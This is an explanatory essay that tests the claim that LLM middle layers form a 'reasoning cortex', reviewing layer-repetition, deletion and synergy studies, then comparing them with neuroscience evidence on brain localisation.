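In mid-2024, a language model called RYS-XLarge took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of openly available models by their scores on six benchmarks. David Noel Ng made it without any training, by taking an existing model, Qwen2-72B, and running seven of its middle layers twice, as he explains in *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026). Based on which repeats helped, he inferred that the early layers encode the input in an abstract form, the middle layers are a "reasoning cortex", and the late layers decode the result into words.

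Almost any large change to a trained network makes it worse, so an improvement needs explaining. Ng attributes it to a second pass of reasoning, but some other explanations don't require a "reasoning cortex".

### Repeating every possible block

Ng's method considers every block of consecutive layers. For a pair of numbers (i, j), the model runs as usual up to layer j − 1, then jumps back to layer i and continues from there to the end. In a model with 64 layers, the pair (24, 35) gives this order:

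0, 1, …, 34, 24, 25, …, 34, 35, …, 63

Layers 24 to 34 run twice, and no weights change. A model with N layers has N(N + 1)/2 blocks of consecutive layers, which is 2,080 when N is 64. Ng repeats each block in turn, scores the resulting model, and plots the gains and losses as a heatmap.

He had many variants to score, so he used two quick tests of 16 questions each. A hobbyist who reused them describes them in Austin's Nerdy Things' *One Layer, +12%*. One is hard arithmetic, such as finding the cube root of a thirteen-digit number. The model must answer with a single whole number and no working, and it gets partial credit for correct digits. The other comes from EQ-Bench, in which the model reads about social situations and rates the strength of four emotions from 0 to 10.

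In *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), Ng ran the scan on a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. Repeating layers 24 to 34 raised the arithmetic score by 0.12 and the emotion score by 0.09, where a perfect score is 1. Repeating layers near either end of the network hurt performance. He also measured 3,024 combinations of several blocks, and the best one raised the two scores by a total of 0.24.

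The winner among thousands of variants on 32 questions will owe part of its score to luck. Ng dealt with this by retesting 397 of the best variants on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 social scenarios. Four of them offered the best score for their size:

| Layers repeated | Added size | Arithmetic | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1.6% | +0.018 | +0.095 |
| 31 to 33 | 4.7% | +0.021 | +0.097 |
| 30 to 34 | 7.8% | +0.028 | +0.098 |
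| 26 to 33 | 12.5% | +0.028 | +0.101 |

The gain also appears on new questions, but it is about half as large. The best total there is 0.13, though some of the drop may come from the different mix of arithmetic questions.

The table fits poorly with the idea of a circuit. In his first post, Ng reported that repeating a single layer almost never helps, and he concluded that the middle layers form multi-layer units that have to run together. Here, repeating layer 33 alone gives 87% of the best total. Ng still sees the result as support for a core unit around layers 30 to 34, and jokes that counting layer 33 as a block "makes the story nicer". In an earlier sweep on the 16 social scenarios, repeating a single layer never raised the emotion score by more than 0.013, which suggests that such a small test can be very misleading.

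Nearly four fifths of the improvement is in rating emotions, which may involve reasoning but may also depend on how the model uses a scale from 0 to 10. Both of Ng's test sets may require reasoning, so the scan can't show that the middle layers contribute more to reasoning than to other things.

### A format shared between languages

Ng's second line of evidence comes from Evan Maunder, who read Ng's first post and then gave a model the same sentence in English, Mandarin and Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. At each layer, Maunder compared the model's internal vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The vectors for the three versions converged within a few layers, stayed almost identical through the middle of the network and separated again at the end.

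Ng then varied the content as well as the language, using a sentence about photosynthesis and a line of verse about moonlight on the sea, each in English and Chinese. Averaged across the layers of Qwen3.5-27B, similarity was 0.920 for texts with the same content in different languages, 0.882 for texts with different content in the same language, and 0.835 for texts that differed in both.

To bring out the differences, he subtracted the average of the four texts' vectors at each layer. The vectors then differed mainly by language in layers 0 to 5, mainly by content from about layer 10 to layer 50, and by language again from about layer 55.

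Ng compares only four texts, and they differ in style as well as topic, so some of what he calls content may be the difference between textbook prose and poetry. Subtracting the average also makes some negative similarities unavoidable. The four vectors then sum to zero, so if they have equal lengths, their six pairwise similarities must average −1/3. If the two same-content pairs score 0.8, the other four must average −0.9. Ng takes the negative similarities in the middle layers, between the two English texts and between the two Chinese ones, as evidence that the model is actively separating content from language, but the subtraction alone could produce them.

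A shared format in the middle layers is still plausible, and Ng uses it to explain his heatmaps. If layers 24 and 34 read and write vectors in the same format, layer 24 can process the output of layer 34, while a layer suited to raw tokens can't. This is a good explanation of where a model tolerates repeated layers. But it would work equally well if the middle layers were looking up facts or tracking grammar, so it gives no particular reason to call them a reasoning cortex.

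### Deleting, swapping and shuffling

Other researchers had already removed and rearranged layers, and described the results in plainer words. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each layer in turn and swapped each pair of adjacent layers in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, testing them on a million tokens. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original models' prediction accuracy.

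The ends of the network were the exception. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in the Pythia models, but GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same. In the middle, swapping neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting a layer, so some neighbouring layers seem able to work in either order.

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements and proposed four stages:

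| Stage | Proposed job | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins tokens into words and names | Early attention concentrates more on the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds up information about the text | Probes improve, but the readout stays far from the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns that information into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about the midpoint |
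| Residual sharpening | Clears away unneeded features and adjusts confidence | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Each of these names describes an operation that a researcher can look for without comparing the model to a brain. There is also positive evidence for detokenization, of a kind that the "sensory" label for Claude's early layers lacks. In Pythia 2.8B, for example, an attention head in layer 2 carries information from the earlier tokens of a long word to its last token.

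Lad and colleagues call the boundaries fuzzy and say that several stages can run at once. They place the start of the turn towards output around halfway through the network, whereas Ng's decoding layers begin about 86% of the way through and Anthropic's "motor" band in Claude begins at 92%. The studies used different models and different measurements: one counted neurons that promote tokens, another compared languages, and the third checked a readout against the next token. If networks had a single border between reasoning and output, these methods ought to find it at similar depths.

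Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged long stretches of middle layers at once. They compare the layers to painters on an assembly line, each adding a few strokes to a canvas before passing it on. Most of their experiments use Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. They tested this model on science questions, common sense, school mathematics, pronoun puzzles and word prediction, and scaled the scores so that 0 matches guessing and 1 matches the full model.

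Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one did by far the most damage, and scores soon fell to the level of guessing. Next, from most to least harmful, came skipping the middle layers, running them in parallel (with each layer given the same input and the outputs averaged), reversing their order, and shuffling them at random. Running the layers in parallel and feeding the averaged result through them three times was, along with shuffling, the least harmful change.

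The middle layers of Llama2-7B do different jobs, since copies of one cannot replace the rest. They work on vectors in a common format and depend only partly on their order, since reversing them does not ruin the result. Mistral-7B behaved much the same way, but reordering harmed Pythia-6.9B more.

When Sun and colleagues ran layers in parallel, scores fell most on school mathematics problems and declined gradually on every other benchmark. In one example, the altered model set up a shopping problem correctly but multiplied $16.50 by 3 and got $50.50. These results are better evidence than Ng's that the middle layers carry out some steps of reasoning in sequence, because scores fell more on tasks that depend on sequence. They suggest that these steps are spread over a long stretch of the network rather than confined to a compact group of layers.

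Sun and colleagues also ran layers of Llama2-7B two or three times, but the model never scored higher than it did unmodified. They generally used blocks centred on the middle of the network, whereas Ng searched the whole network for the best block, so a better choice of block might have helped. But repeating layers clearly does not automatically improve a transformer.

### Self-repair

The missing layers may have been doing substantial work even though the networks in these experiments were robust to losing them. Lad and colleagues connect this robustness with self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for the loss of earlier ones. They suspect that training builds many shallow paths through the residual stream, so no prediction depends heavily on any one path.

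Suppose that layer 12 adds 5 points to the score of the correct token, and layer 20 normally adds 1. When researchers delete layer 12, the stream reaching layer 20 changes, and layer 20 adds 4 points instead of 1. The total falls from 6 to 4, so the drop of 2 points understates the 5 points that layer 12 had been adding.

Researchers could measure layer 12's direct contribution by removing it while holding the later layers' additions at their normal values. Simply deleting the layer and letting the rest of the network respond instead measures how well the network performs without it.

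### Early layers, single layers and double peaks

Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, duplicated only the attention part of layers and tested the models on a range of language tasks. Duplicating the initial layers once or twice often improved performance significantly, with or without further training. Ng repeated whole layers, including their MLPs, so the findings can both be right. Together they make it hard to conclude that layers do the reasoning because repeating them helps, since the first few layers of some models would then qualify too.

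The scan by Austin's Nerdy Things has a similar problem. The blogger tried all 666 blocks of the 36-layer Qwen3-4B and saw the same division into encoding, reasoning and decoding zones. But 14 of the 35 single-layer repeats he counted beat the unmodified model, and the second best repeated layer 5, which is close to the input.

The highest total came from repeating layers 14 to 35. In that variant the model runs to its last layer and feeds the result back into layer 14, so it repeats all the supposed decoding layers. According to the post, repeating those layers produces garbage. The exact ranking may not hold up, because all these scores come from the same 32 questions used to select the winners, but the top result still conflicts with the proposed anatomy.

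Probes complicate the idea that layers become steadily more abstract. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, gave two Llama models short texts such as "A church and organ" and trained probes on each layer. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 28 layers, the order in which information peaked suggests a hierarchy. Properties of single objects were easiest to read in layers 2 to 7, relations between two objects in layers 8 to 12, and four-part analogies in layers 10 to 15.

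In the 80-layer, 70-billion-parameter model, relations and analogies peaked twice, at layers 12 to 16 and again at layers 25 to 33, with a marked dip between. Bogdan suggests that the level of abstraction rises, falls and rises again, or that several hierarchies run in parallel. In the dip, attention outputs increasingly carried information about objects mentioned roughly 100 words earlier, so the layers there may be processing the wider text.

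The network may not use the information these probes detect, so the two peaks are not necessarily two stages of reasoning. But a map with one reasoning region in the middle does not predict two peaks, and they appeared only in the larger model.

### What a second pass could be doing

Let h be the residual stream on entry to a block, and let g(h) be everything the block adds. One pass gives h + g(h), and two passes give

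h + g(h) + g(h + g(h))

The last term is the whole difference between the modified model and the original, and it could help for several reasons.

In Ng's view, the second pass does further reasoning. If the block can follow one link in a chain, such as from a person to their teacher, a second pass could follow the next link. The second pass would then need the result of the first to do something new.

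Another possibility is that each middle layer moves the stream slightly closer to a good prediction, as Sun's painters improve a canvas. An extra step in the same direction, which any compatible layer could provide, may bring it closer still. This would fit the finding that repeating a single layer works nearly as well as repeating a block of eight.

Repeating layers might also help by weakening the effect of harmful later layers. Layers rescale the stream before they read it, so the effect of a fixed addition depends on the length of the stream's vector. If that vector has length 10 and a late layer adds a harmful vector of length 2, the addition is a fifth of the stream's length. If the second pass lengthens the stream's vector to 14, the same addition is only a seventh. Some late layers may well be harmful, since Lad and colleagues cite work in which late layers moved a model away from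 the correct token and pruning such layers improved it.

These explanations make different predictions, and the tests are not hard to run:

| Change to the model | Further reasoning | Refinement | Weakening a harmful layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double g(h) without a second pass | Little or no gain | Some gain | Most of the gain |
| Shrink what later layers add, with no repeat | No gain | No gain | Most of the gain |
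| Repeat the block on chains of 1 to 5 links | Gain mainly on chains just too long for the original | Gain at most lengths | No special link with length |

The chains should use invented names so that the model can't recall the answers, and the model should have to answer without writing out its reasoning. If the second pass follows another link, a readout should show one person after the first pass and that person's teacher after the second. Replacing the first person with someone else between the passes should then change the final answer to match.

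The comparison also needs tasks that involve no chain, and blocks of equal length from other depths. Even a clear success would show only that the block can perform a reasoning step. To call it the model's reasoning cortex, researchers would also have to show that removing it damages reasoning more than other abilities, and that removing other blocks doesn't have the same effect.

### The "synergistic core"

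Another group reached a similar map without repeating any layers. *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the middle layers contain a "synergistic core" that is the physical basis of abstract reasoning and is "remarkably similar to the human brain". Its method and much of its abstract closely follow *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, January 2026), a fuller study that it does not cite, so the two shouldn't count as independent discoveries.

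Both papers use information decomposition, which divides up what two sources A and B reveal about a target Y:

information in A and B together = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Information about a target is redundant if either of two sources provides it alone, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. Suppose A and B are two fair coin tosses and Y is whether they match. Knowing one toss doesn't help you predict Y, but knowing both tells you Y exactly, so there is one bit of synergy. If A and B were both copies of Y, there would be one bit of redundancy instead.

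Standard information theory gives three equations for these four quantities, so researchers must choose a definition for one of them. Zhang and colleagues set redundancy equal to the smaller of the two sources' individual information. If A alone gives 0.3 bits, B alone gives 0.5, and together they give 0.9, then redundancy is 0.3 and synergy is 0.4. With a stricter definition that put redundancy at 0.1, synergy would be 0.2.

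Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain that the smaller-of-the-two rule is standard for variables that follow a bell curve. For other variables, it gives only an upper bound on redundancy. As the example shows, overstating redundancy overstates synergy by the same amount. Rosas, who co-wrote the January study, defends the approach in general, but he and Riedl note that the scores cover only pairs of units, not larger groups.

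Integrated information decomposition extends this to change over time. It measures how much information the state of two units at one token carries about their state at the next, and splits that information into sixteen parts. Both studies use two of these parts, synergy that remains synergy and redundancy that remains redundancy. The units are mostly attention heads. At each generated token, the researchers reduce a head's output vector to a single number, its length, so a head that passes on "Paris" and a head that passes on "Tokyo" get the same value if their output vectors are equally long.

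In Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that synergy dominated in layers 11 to 23 and redundancy in the layers before and after. They call persistent synergy "abstract" and persistent redundancy "memory", and conclude that the middle layers do abstract reasoning while the outer ones store and transmit. This conclusion restates the labels. If synergy is instead given McDermott's neutral label, G0034, the finding is that pairs of attention heads in the middle layers score high on a statistic based on how the sizes of their outputs vary together.

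The January study has better evidence that the statistic identifies something important. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also added noise to heads in several models. Accuracy on competition mathematics fell most when they disturbed the most synergistic quarter of heads, less when they disturbed random heads, and least when they disturbed redundant ones.

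They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning while updating only half of its heads. Across five runs of each, updating the synergistic half worked better than updating a random half, and much better than updating the redundant half. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

Zhang and colleagues likewise removed heads in order of their scores and found that losing the "abstract" ones hurt performance most. They report a "performance crash of up to 400 percent", presumably a rise in some measure of error, since accuracy can't fall by more than 100 percent. Both studies compared the results with those from removing redundant heads or heads drawn at random from the whole network. Synergistic heads come mostly from the middle layers, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of synergy from the effect of depth. Removing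 synergistic and non-synergistic heads from the same layers would separate the two effects.

Zhang and colleagues also report that skipping early or late layers has little impact, whereas Lad's group and Sun's found the first layers indispensable. Zhang and colleagues used a different measure, which was how much skipping a layer changed what later layers added. A layer near the end has few later layers to affect.

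The comparison with the brain rests on earlier work by Andrea Luppi and colleagues, who applied the same decomposition to the human brain. They found more redundancy in sensory and motor areas and more synergy in networks associated with complex thought. Luppi also co-wrote the January study, which follows his method closely and finds that in both systems the synergistic connections form an efficient overall network, while the redundant ones cluster into separate groups.

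The similarity between the two sets of statistics is real, and the analysis could have failed to find it. But it does not show that the middle of a language model and the association cortex do the same job. Both systems have to stay close to their inputs at one end and their outputs at the other, which might by itself make activity at the ends more redundant. Running the same analysis on trained networks that process sequences but do nothing resembling abstract thought would be a useful check.

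Zhang and colleagues analysed no brain recordings, and their additional comparisons are weaker. They define a layer's "energy" by how much it changes the length and direction of the residual stream, find more of it in the middle layers, and liken it to the glucose that busy brain regions consume. But the layers of such a model are the same size and perform nearly the same number of calculations for every token, however much they change the stream. They also describe a "physical phase transition" as tasks get harder, but they compared only two sets of science questions, one easy and one challenging, which is too few to distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one.

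## How far the brain itself divides into sensory, association and motor parts

Comparing a network's layers to sensory, association and motor cortex assumes that the brain divides that way. Neuroscientists can now test this assumption better by recording from hundreds of brain regions while an animal sees something, makes a choice and acts on it.

### A decision recorded across the mouse brain

The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups in Europe and the United States, trained 139 mice on the same task in 12 laboratories. A striped patch appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a small wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. The mouse gets a drop of water if it succeeds, or a burst of noise and a delay if it turns the wheel the wrong way. The patch varies from full contrast to invisible, so on some trials the mouse has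 to guess. For 20 to 100 trials at a time, the patch is four times as likely to appear on one side as on the other, and a mouse that notices this can guess better than chance. The mice chose correctly on 81% of all trials and on 59% of the invisible ones.

*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 699 electrode needles in 279 brain regions during this task. Some of the 621,733 neurons counted may be mixed signals from several cells. The main analyses use 62,857 well-isolated neurons from 201 regions.

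The researchers used a decoder to predict something about the trial from a region's activity, much as a probe does with a network's activations. But a mouse that sees the patch on the left usually makes the matching turn, so a decoder could predict where the patch was even from a region that carries only the choice. They therefore also tested single neurons by comparing trials that differed in one respect and matched in the others. The first two rows of this table come from that stricter test.

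| Signal | When they measured it | How widespread it was |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the patch | First 100 ms after it appeared | 0.5% of neurons, and no more than about 10% even in visual cortex |
| Choice | Last 100 ms before the wheel moved | 4% of neurons, with the largest shares in the hindbrain, cerebellum, midbrain and thalamus |
| Reward or noise | First 200 ms after the feedback | Nearly every region |
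| Wheel speed | From 0.2 s before the movement began to 1 s after | Decodable from 163 of 201 regions |

The visual signal spreads much as textbooks would predict. It appears in the visual part of the thalamus after about 34 ms, in primary visual cortex after 42 ms, and in two further visual areas after 57 and 78 ms. At around 100 to 120 ms it reaches parts of the midbrain and hindbrain, where it builds up gradually instead of coming and going. Only a small share of neurons in visual cortex carry the signal, perhaps because each cell there covers a small part of the view and the patch may have appeared elsewhere.

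The choice signal fits the traditional scheme less well. Some of the earliest choice signals appeared in the thalamus and visual cortex, whereas the signal should start in association cortex if association areas make the decision and motor areas carry it out. Some of the strongest were in the midbrain and hindbrain, which the scheme leaves out. Two hindbrain regions also carried information about the patch after the researchers accounted for the choice. Meshulam and colleagues take this to mean that these regions have a role throughout the decision, not only in low-level control of movement.

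The reward signal may largely be another movement signal. When a mouse drank its reward, activity across the brain rose and fell together about ten times a second, in step with its licking. This rhythm was missing after errors.

The International Brain Laboratory says in *Complete brain activity map revealed for the first time* (2025) that its map challenges the traditional hierarchical view of the brain. That is fair for choice and movement, but the visual signal still passes through a sequence of areas. The task also requires little from association cortex, because each position of the patch calls for one well-practised movement. Mice also have proportionally much less association cortex than people.

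### Movement signals in visual cortex

Neuroscientists had already found movement signals in areas they thought of as sensory. In *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity* (2019), Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice that were free to run on a floating ball, mostly in darkness. They filmed each mouse's face and used the facial movements to predict the neural activity.

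Some of the activity was unpredictable noise, so the researchers estimated how much was reliable. Running speed, pupil size and whisker movement together predicted 17% of the reliable part, while sixteen dimensions of facial movement predicted 31%. In three other mice, facial movement also partly predicted activity in the frontal cortex, hippocampus, thalamus, midbrain and other areas.

Visual cortex can carry movement signals and still process images. Stringer and colleagues found that the same cells respond to both images and movement, but that the two produce patterns of activity across the population that overlap in only one dimension. For example, if an image raises the activity of two cells by 1 each, while a movement raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1, then the sum of their activity depends only on the image and the difference depends only on the movement. Another brain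 area could therefore recover either signal separately.

*Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements* (Musall et al., 2019) reports that when mice performed a familiar task, movements dominated activity across the cortex, especially movements the task did not require. Neurons whose activity looked alike when averaged over trials often reflected quite different mixtures of movement and thought. "Decision" signals found all over the brain may therefore reflect movement, because an animal that fidgets in a particular way before choosing left will produce them everywhere. However, *Anterior cingulate cortex mixes retrospective cognitive signals and ongoing movement signatures* (2025) reports that neurons in one frontal area of the mouse brain carry information about previous trials that posture and movement don't fully explain.

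Animals other than mice show the pattern too. The introduction to *Global change in brain state during spontaneous and forced walk in Drosophila* lists reports of movement signals throughout the brains of nematode worms, zebrafish larvae and flies, including areas that biologists had thought were purely sensory.

### Which areas the decision needs

A region can carry a signal even when the animal doesn't need that region for the task. The signal might be a copy of a command from another region, or it might reflect the feeling of the paws on the wheel or a general change in alertness whenever the animal moves. Meshulam and colleagues cite several studies in which silencing a region with decision signals had little effect on behaviour.

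In *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex in a visual decision* (2021), Peter Zatka-Haas and colleagues tested which parts of the cortex carry signals about the stimulus and movement in a similar wheel-turning task, and which parts mice need to make their choices. They found movement-related activity across the whole upper surface of the cortex, but information about the stimulus mainly in visual areas and one frontal area. When they used light to switch off small patches of cortex, the mice's choices were biased only if the patches were in the visual areas or that frontal area. The widespread movement signals, at least in the cortex, don't seem to have been necessary for the choice.

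So researchers can decode a choice from far more regions than the choice depends on. Silencing regions one at a time can also miss some that the choice does depend on, because other regions may compensate, just as later layers of a transformer can make up for a deleted one. And silencing a region disturbs everything it connects to, so a change in behaviour doesn't prove that the silenced region contributes directly to the choice.

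### The best evidence for localisation

Motor cortex is still the clearest case of localisation. In 1870, Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig applied weak currents to the exposed cortex of dogs and found places where this moved particular muscles on the opposite side of the body. In the 1930s, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield mapped the human motor strip in the same way during operations on conscious patients. The points that moved the leg lay near the top of the brain, with those for the hand further down the side and those for the face below them. A stroke that destroys the hand part of the strip weakens the hand, so the effects of damage match those of stimulation. Such agreement is about the strongest evidence there is for localisation.

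The motor cortex does more than control individual muscles. Michael Graziano and colleagues (2002) stimulated points in the motor cortex of monkeys for half a second, much longer than usual, and produced whole actions. Stimulating one point made a monkey close its hand, bring it to its mouth and open its mouth. Evan Gordon and colleagues (2023) scanned people's brains in great detail and found that the motor cortex's zones for the foot, hand and mouth alternate with zones that connect to networks for planning and control.

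Other localised functions involve neither raw sensation nor movement. Kanwisher (2010), in *Functional specificity in the human brain*, argues that a patch on the underside of the brain, the fusiform face area, responds about twice as strongly to faces as to anything else. It responds to faces in photographs and cartoons, and even to the faces of cats. Damage near it can impair face recognition in particular. Kanwisher describes similar areas for places and bodies. Disrupting the body area with magnetic pulses makes people worse at perceiving bodies, but not faces or the shapes of objects.

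Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) argue in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* that a set of frontal and temporal areas, usually in the left hemisphere, is specialised for language. They find these areas in each person with a localizer, a scan that compares reading sentences with reading lists of made-up words. The areas respond at least twice as strongly to language as to anything else the researchers tested, including music, arithmetic and reasoning about what other people think. In *The language network is not engaged in object categorization* (2023), they responded about as weakly to sorting objects into categories as to reading made-up words.

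Studies of patients support the same conclusion. People with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can often still do arithmetic, solve reasoning problems and appreciate music. Judging the meaning of pictures produces a weak response in the language areas of healthy people, but patients with severe aphasia can do this task normally. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that such weak responses may be side effects.

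The language network is good evidence for localisation, but it doesn't fit neatly into a sequence from input to output. The same areas are active when people listen, read, speak and type, while other areas process speech sounds and control the movements of speaking. Fedorenko and colleagues say newer findings overturn older models that put comprehension and production in separate places.

### From damage to function

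Critics have questioned the inference from damage to function for as long as neurologists have made it. In 1874, the English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson warned that locating the damage that destroys speech is not the same as locating speech. A lesion can disrupt a function carried out elsewhere by cutting the fibres between two healthy areas or by depriving a distant area of input it needs.

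Jackson accepted some localisation. He had watched epileptic seizures spread from the thumb to the hand and then up the arm, and had inferred, before anyone had stimulated the brain, that it contains an orderly map of movements. His warning is about what damage alone can prove. Localisationists can answer it when other methods support the evidence from damage, as they do for the motor strip. A double dissociation also helps, although researchers have since questioned its logic by testing it on a microprocessor.

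Jackson's warning still partly applies to language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that people usually recover quickly from damage to a small part of the language network, and that lasting deficits typically require extensive damage that includes the connecting fibres. This pattern is consistent with a network that has spare capacity, but it makes each part's contribution hard to identify.

Frisch (2014), in *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological*, extends the objection using the work of the neurologist Kurt Goldstein, who thought that a patient's symptoms partly reflect how the whole person adapts to an injury. For example, a patient who avoids conversation may be protecting himself from failure, in which case his silence is weak evidence of what the damaged tissue used to do. Researchers can reduce this problem with narrow tests but can't remove it.

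In the 1920s the psychologist Karl Lashley challenged localisation by removing different amounts of cortex from rats and having them learn mazes. The number of errors a rat made depended mainly on how much cortex it had lost, and hardly on which part. Lashley concluded that large parts of the cortex could stand in for one another in learning.

Lashley's maze results are better evidence that mazes are a poor test of localisation than that the cortex is uniform. A rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own movements. If a separate area supports each of these methods, losing one area does moderate harm, and a larger lesion does more harm because it destroys more of them. Total damage would then predict the number of errors even if every area were completely specialised. Lashley's own work on vision supports this reading. Rats without visual cortex couldn't tell patterns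 apart, while rats with a small remnant of it often could.

### From activity to function

Brain scanning gave localisationists much more evidence and their critics new claims to dispute. In *The New Phrenology* (2001), the psychologist William Uttal compared the results with the nineteenth-century practice of reading character from bumps on the skull. His main premise was that psychologists have no agreed list of the mind's parts. If "attention" or "working memory" is not a single thing, even a very precise scanner can't locate it.

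Fedorenko and colleagues accept part of this. They call "language" a convenient shorthand, because the network responds as strongly to unconnected sentences as to a story, so following a story must depend on something else. The network also has no separate areas for grammar and word meaning, though many linguists might have expected them. They think researchers should revise their categories as evidence comes in. They have also removed part of the angular gyrus from the network, because it passed the localizer but turned out to respond to meaningful things other than language.

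Revising the categories to fit the brain can look circular. In *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) object that researchers define the language network by its response to language and then report that it responds to language. They add that averaging thousands of measurements within the network's areas hides the variation there, and that even a single feature of language, such as a type of sentence, involves the whole brain.

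The objection about circularity is weaker than the one about averaging. A localizer guarantees that the selected areas prefer sentences to made-up words, but not that they will ignore music and arithmetic. The researchers also use separate data to find the areas and to measure their responses. And *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* (2020) identifies a candidate language network from areas whose activity fluctuates together in each person, then shows that the network responds selectively to meaningful sentences. Averaging remains a concern because an area with a low average response to music could contain a few cells that respond to it strongly.

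Michael Anderson made a broader challenge in *Neural reuse* (2010), arguing that evolution and development keep putting existing circuits to new uses, so most regions should serve many functions. Across 1,469 scanning experiments, a typical region of cortex was active in nine of eleven kinds of task, such as vision, language, memory and reasoning. When the cortex was divided into nearly a thousand smaller pieces, a typical piece was still active in about four of the eleven.

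Much of this overlap could come from averaging across people. The language areas lie next to areas that respond to mental effort of any kind, and the border between them varies from person to person. At the same position on a standard brain map, Ann may have a language area and Ben an effort area, so averaging their results makes it look as if one area does both jobs. Dividing the brain into smaller pieces doesn't solve this, because most of the original studies had already averaged results across their subjects. When researchers locate the areas in each person first, the overlap becomes much smaller for language and faces. They have shown this for only a handful of regions, and in much of the rest of the brain, areas may commonly have more than one function.

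Russell Poldrack's criticism is about how researchers interpret a scan. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), he discussed what he called reverse inference, which means seeing that an area is active and concluding that the person is using a particular mental process. Whether this is reasonable depends on how often the area is active without that process:

P(process | active) = P(active | process) · P(process) / P(active)

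Poldrack estimated how strongly activity in Broca's area, a frontal region traditionally linked to speech, indicates that a task involves language. In a database of published results, the area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19.1%) and in 199 of 2,353 that didn't (8.5%). If the probability that a task involves language is 50% beforehand, seeing activity in Broca's area raises it to 0.191 / (0.191 + 0.085), or about 69%. This is much weaker evidence than a typical newspaper story about a brain scan suggests.

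Kanwisher distinguishes between a function that activates one region more than other regions and a region that responds to one function more than to other functions. Only the second supports reverse inference, and she notes that most imaging studies claim only the first. If an area were selective enough to be active in 80% of language tasks and 5% of others, the same starting point would give a 94% probability that a language task was under way when the area was active.

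The last of these criticisms, from Noble, Curtiss and colleagues (2024) in *The tip of the iceberg*, is that coloured maps produced by standard methods show only the strongest part of a signal that covers much of the brain. Suppose a task raises activity by 1% in region A and 0.3% in region B, and because of noise only changes above 0.5% pass the statistical test. The map shows only A. With sixteen times as much data, the cut-off falls to about 0.125%, and B appears too. Javier Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues took a similar approach in 2012, scanning three people a hundred times each during a simple visual task. They found activity in time with the task in more than 95% of the brain.

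A claim of specialisation still depends on the difference in response size, and region A responds more than three times as strongly as region B both before and after the extra scans. The weak response in B may also be unnecessary for the task, like the language areas' response to pictures. A thresholded map therefore doesn't reliably show where activity stops, but it can still show correctly where activity is greatest.

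Noble and colleagues expect specialised circuits for basic and automatic processes, such as the orderly map of the visual field in visual cortex, and more distributed circuits for newer and more complex abilities. They also argue that different tissue can support the same function. For example, Fedorenko and colleagues report that after a stroke in early childhood, the language network can develop in the right hemisphere with no noticeable effect on behaviour. Language in such a child is still localised, though not in the usual areas.

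### The classical sandwich

One can accept all of these specialised regions and still doubt that the brain works through perception, thought and action in that order. The philosopher Susan Hurley called this picture the "classical sandwich" in *Consciousness in Action* (1998), with perception and action as the bread and cognition as the filling that separates them.

Hurley thought the picture confuses perception with input and action with output. Perception can depend on signals the brain sends out as well as those it receives. When someone with a paralysed eye muscle tries to look to the side, the scene seems to jump, even though the image on the retina has not moved. She suggested that the brain may instead consist of many loops, each running from the senses to the muscles and back through the world. One loop might keep an animal upright while another steers it towards food, and neither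 would have to pass through a central system for thinking.

The neuroscientist Paul Cisek developed a more specific alternative in 2007, the affordance competition hypothesis. In his account, the brain starts preparing several possible actions as soon as it detects opportunities for them. These preparations compete while more information comes in, and the outcome is the decision.

Cisek and John Kalaska had tested the idea on monkeys in 2005. They showed a monkey two possible targets in different colours, and later a signal indicating which colour to reach for. If deciding comes before planning, cells that prepare movements should become active only after the signal. Instead, cells in the premotor cortex, just in front of the motor strip, represented both reaches at once. When the signal came, activity for the chosen reach grew and activity for the other faded.

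The brain-wide recordings from mice fit this account fairly well, since choice signals build up at similar times in many regions, including those that control movement. When Meshulam and colleagues checked whether activity in one region helped predict later activity in another, the prediction mostly worked in both directions. But these are correlations, and the mice, like Cisek's monkeys, could prepare their movements while still deciding.

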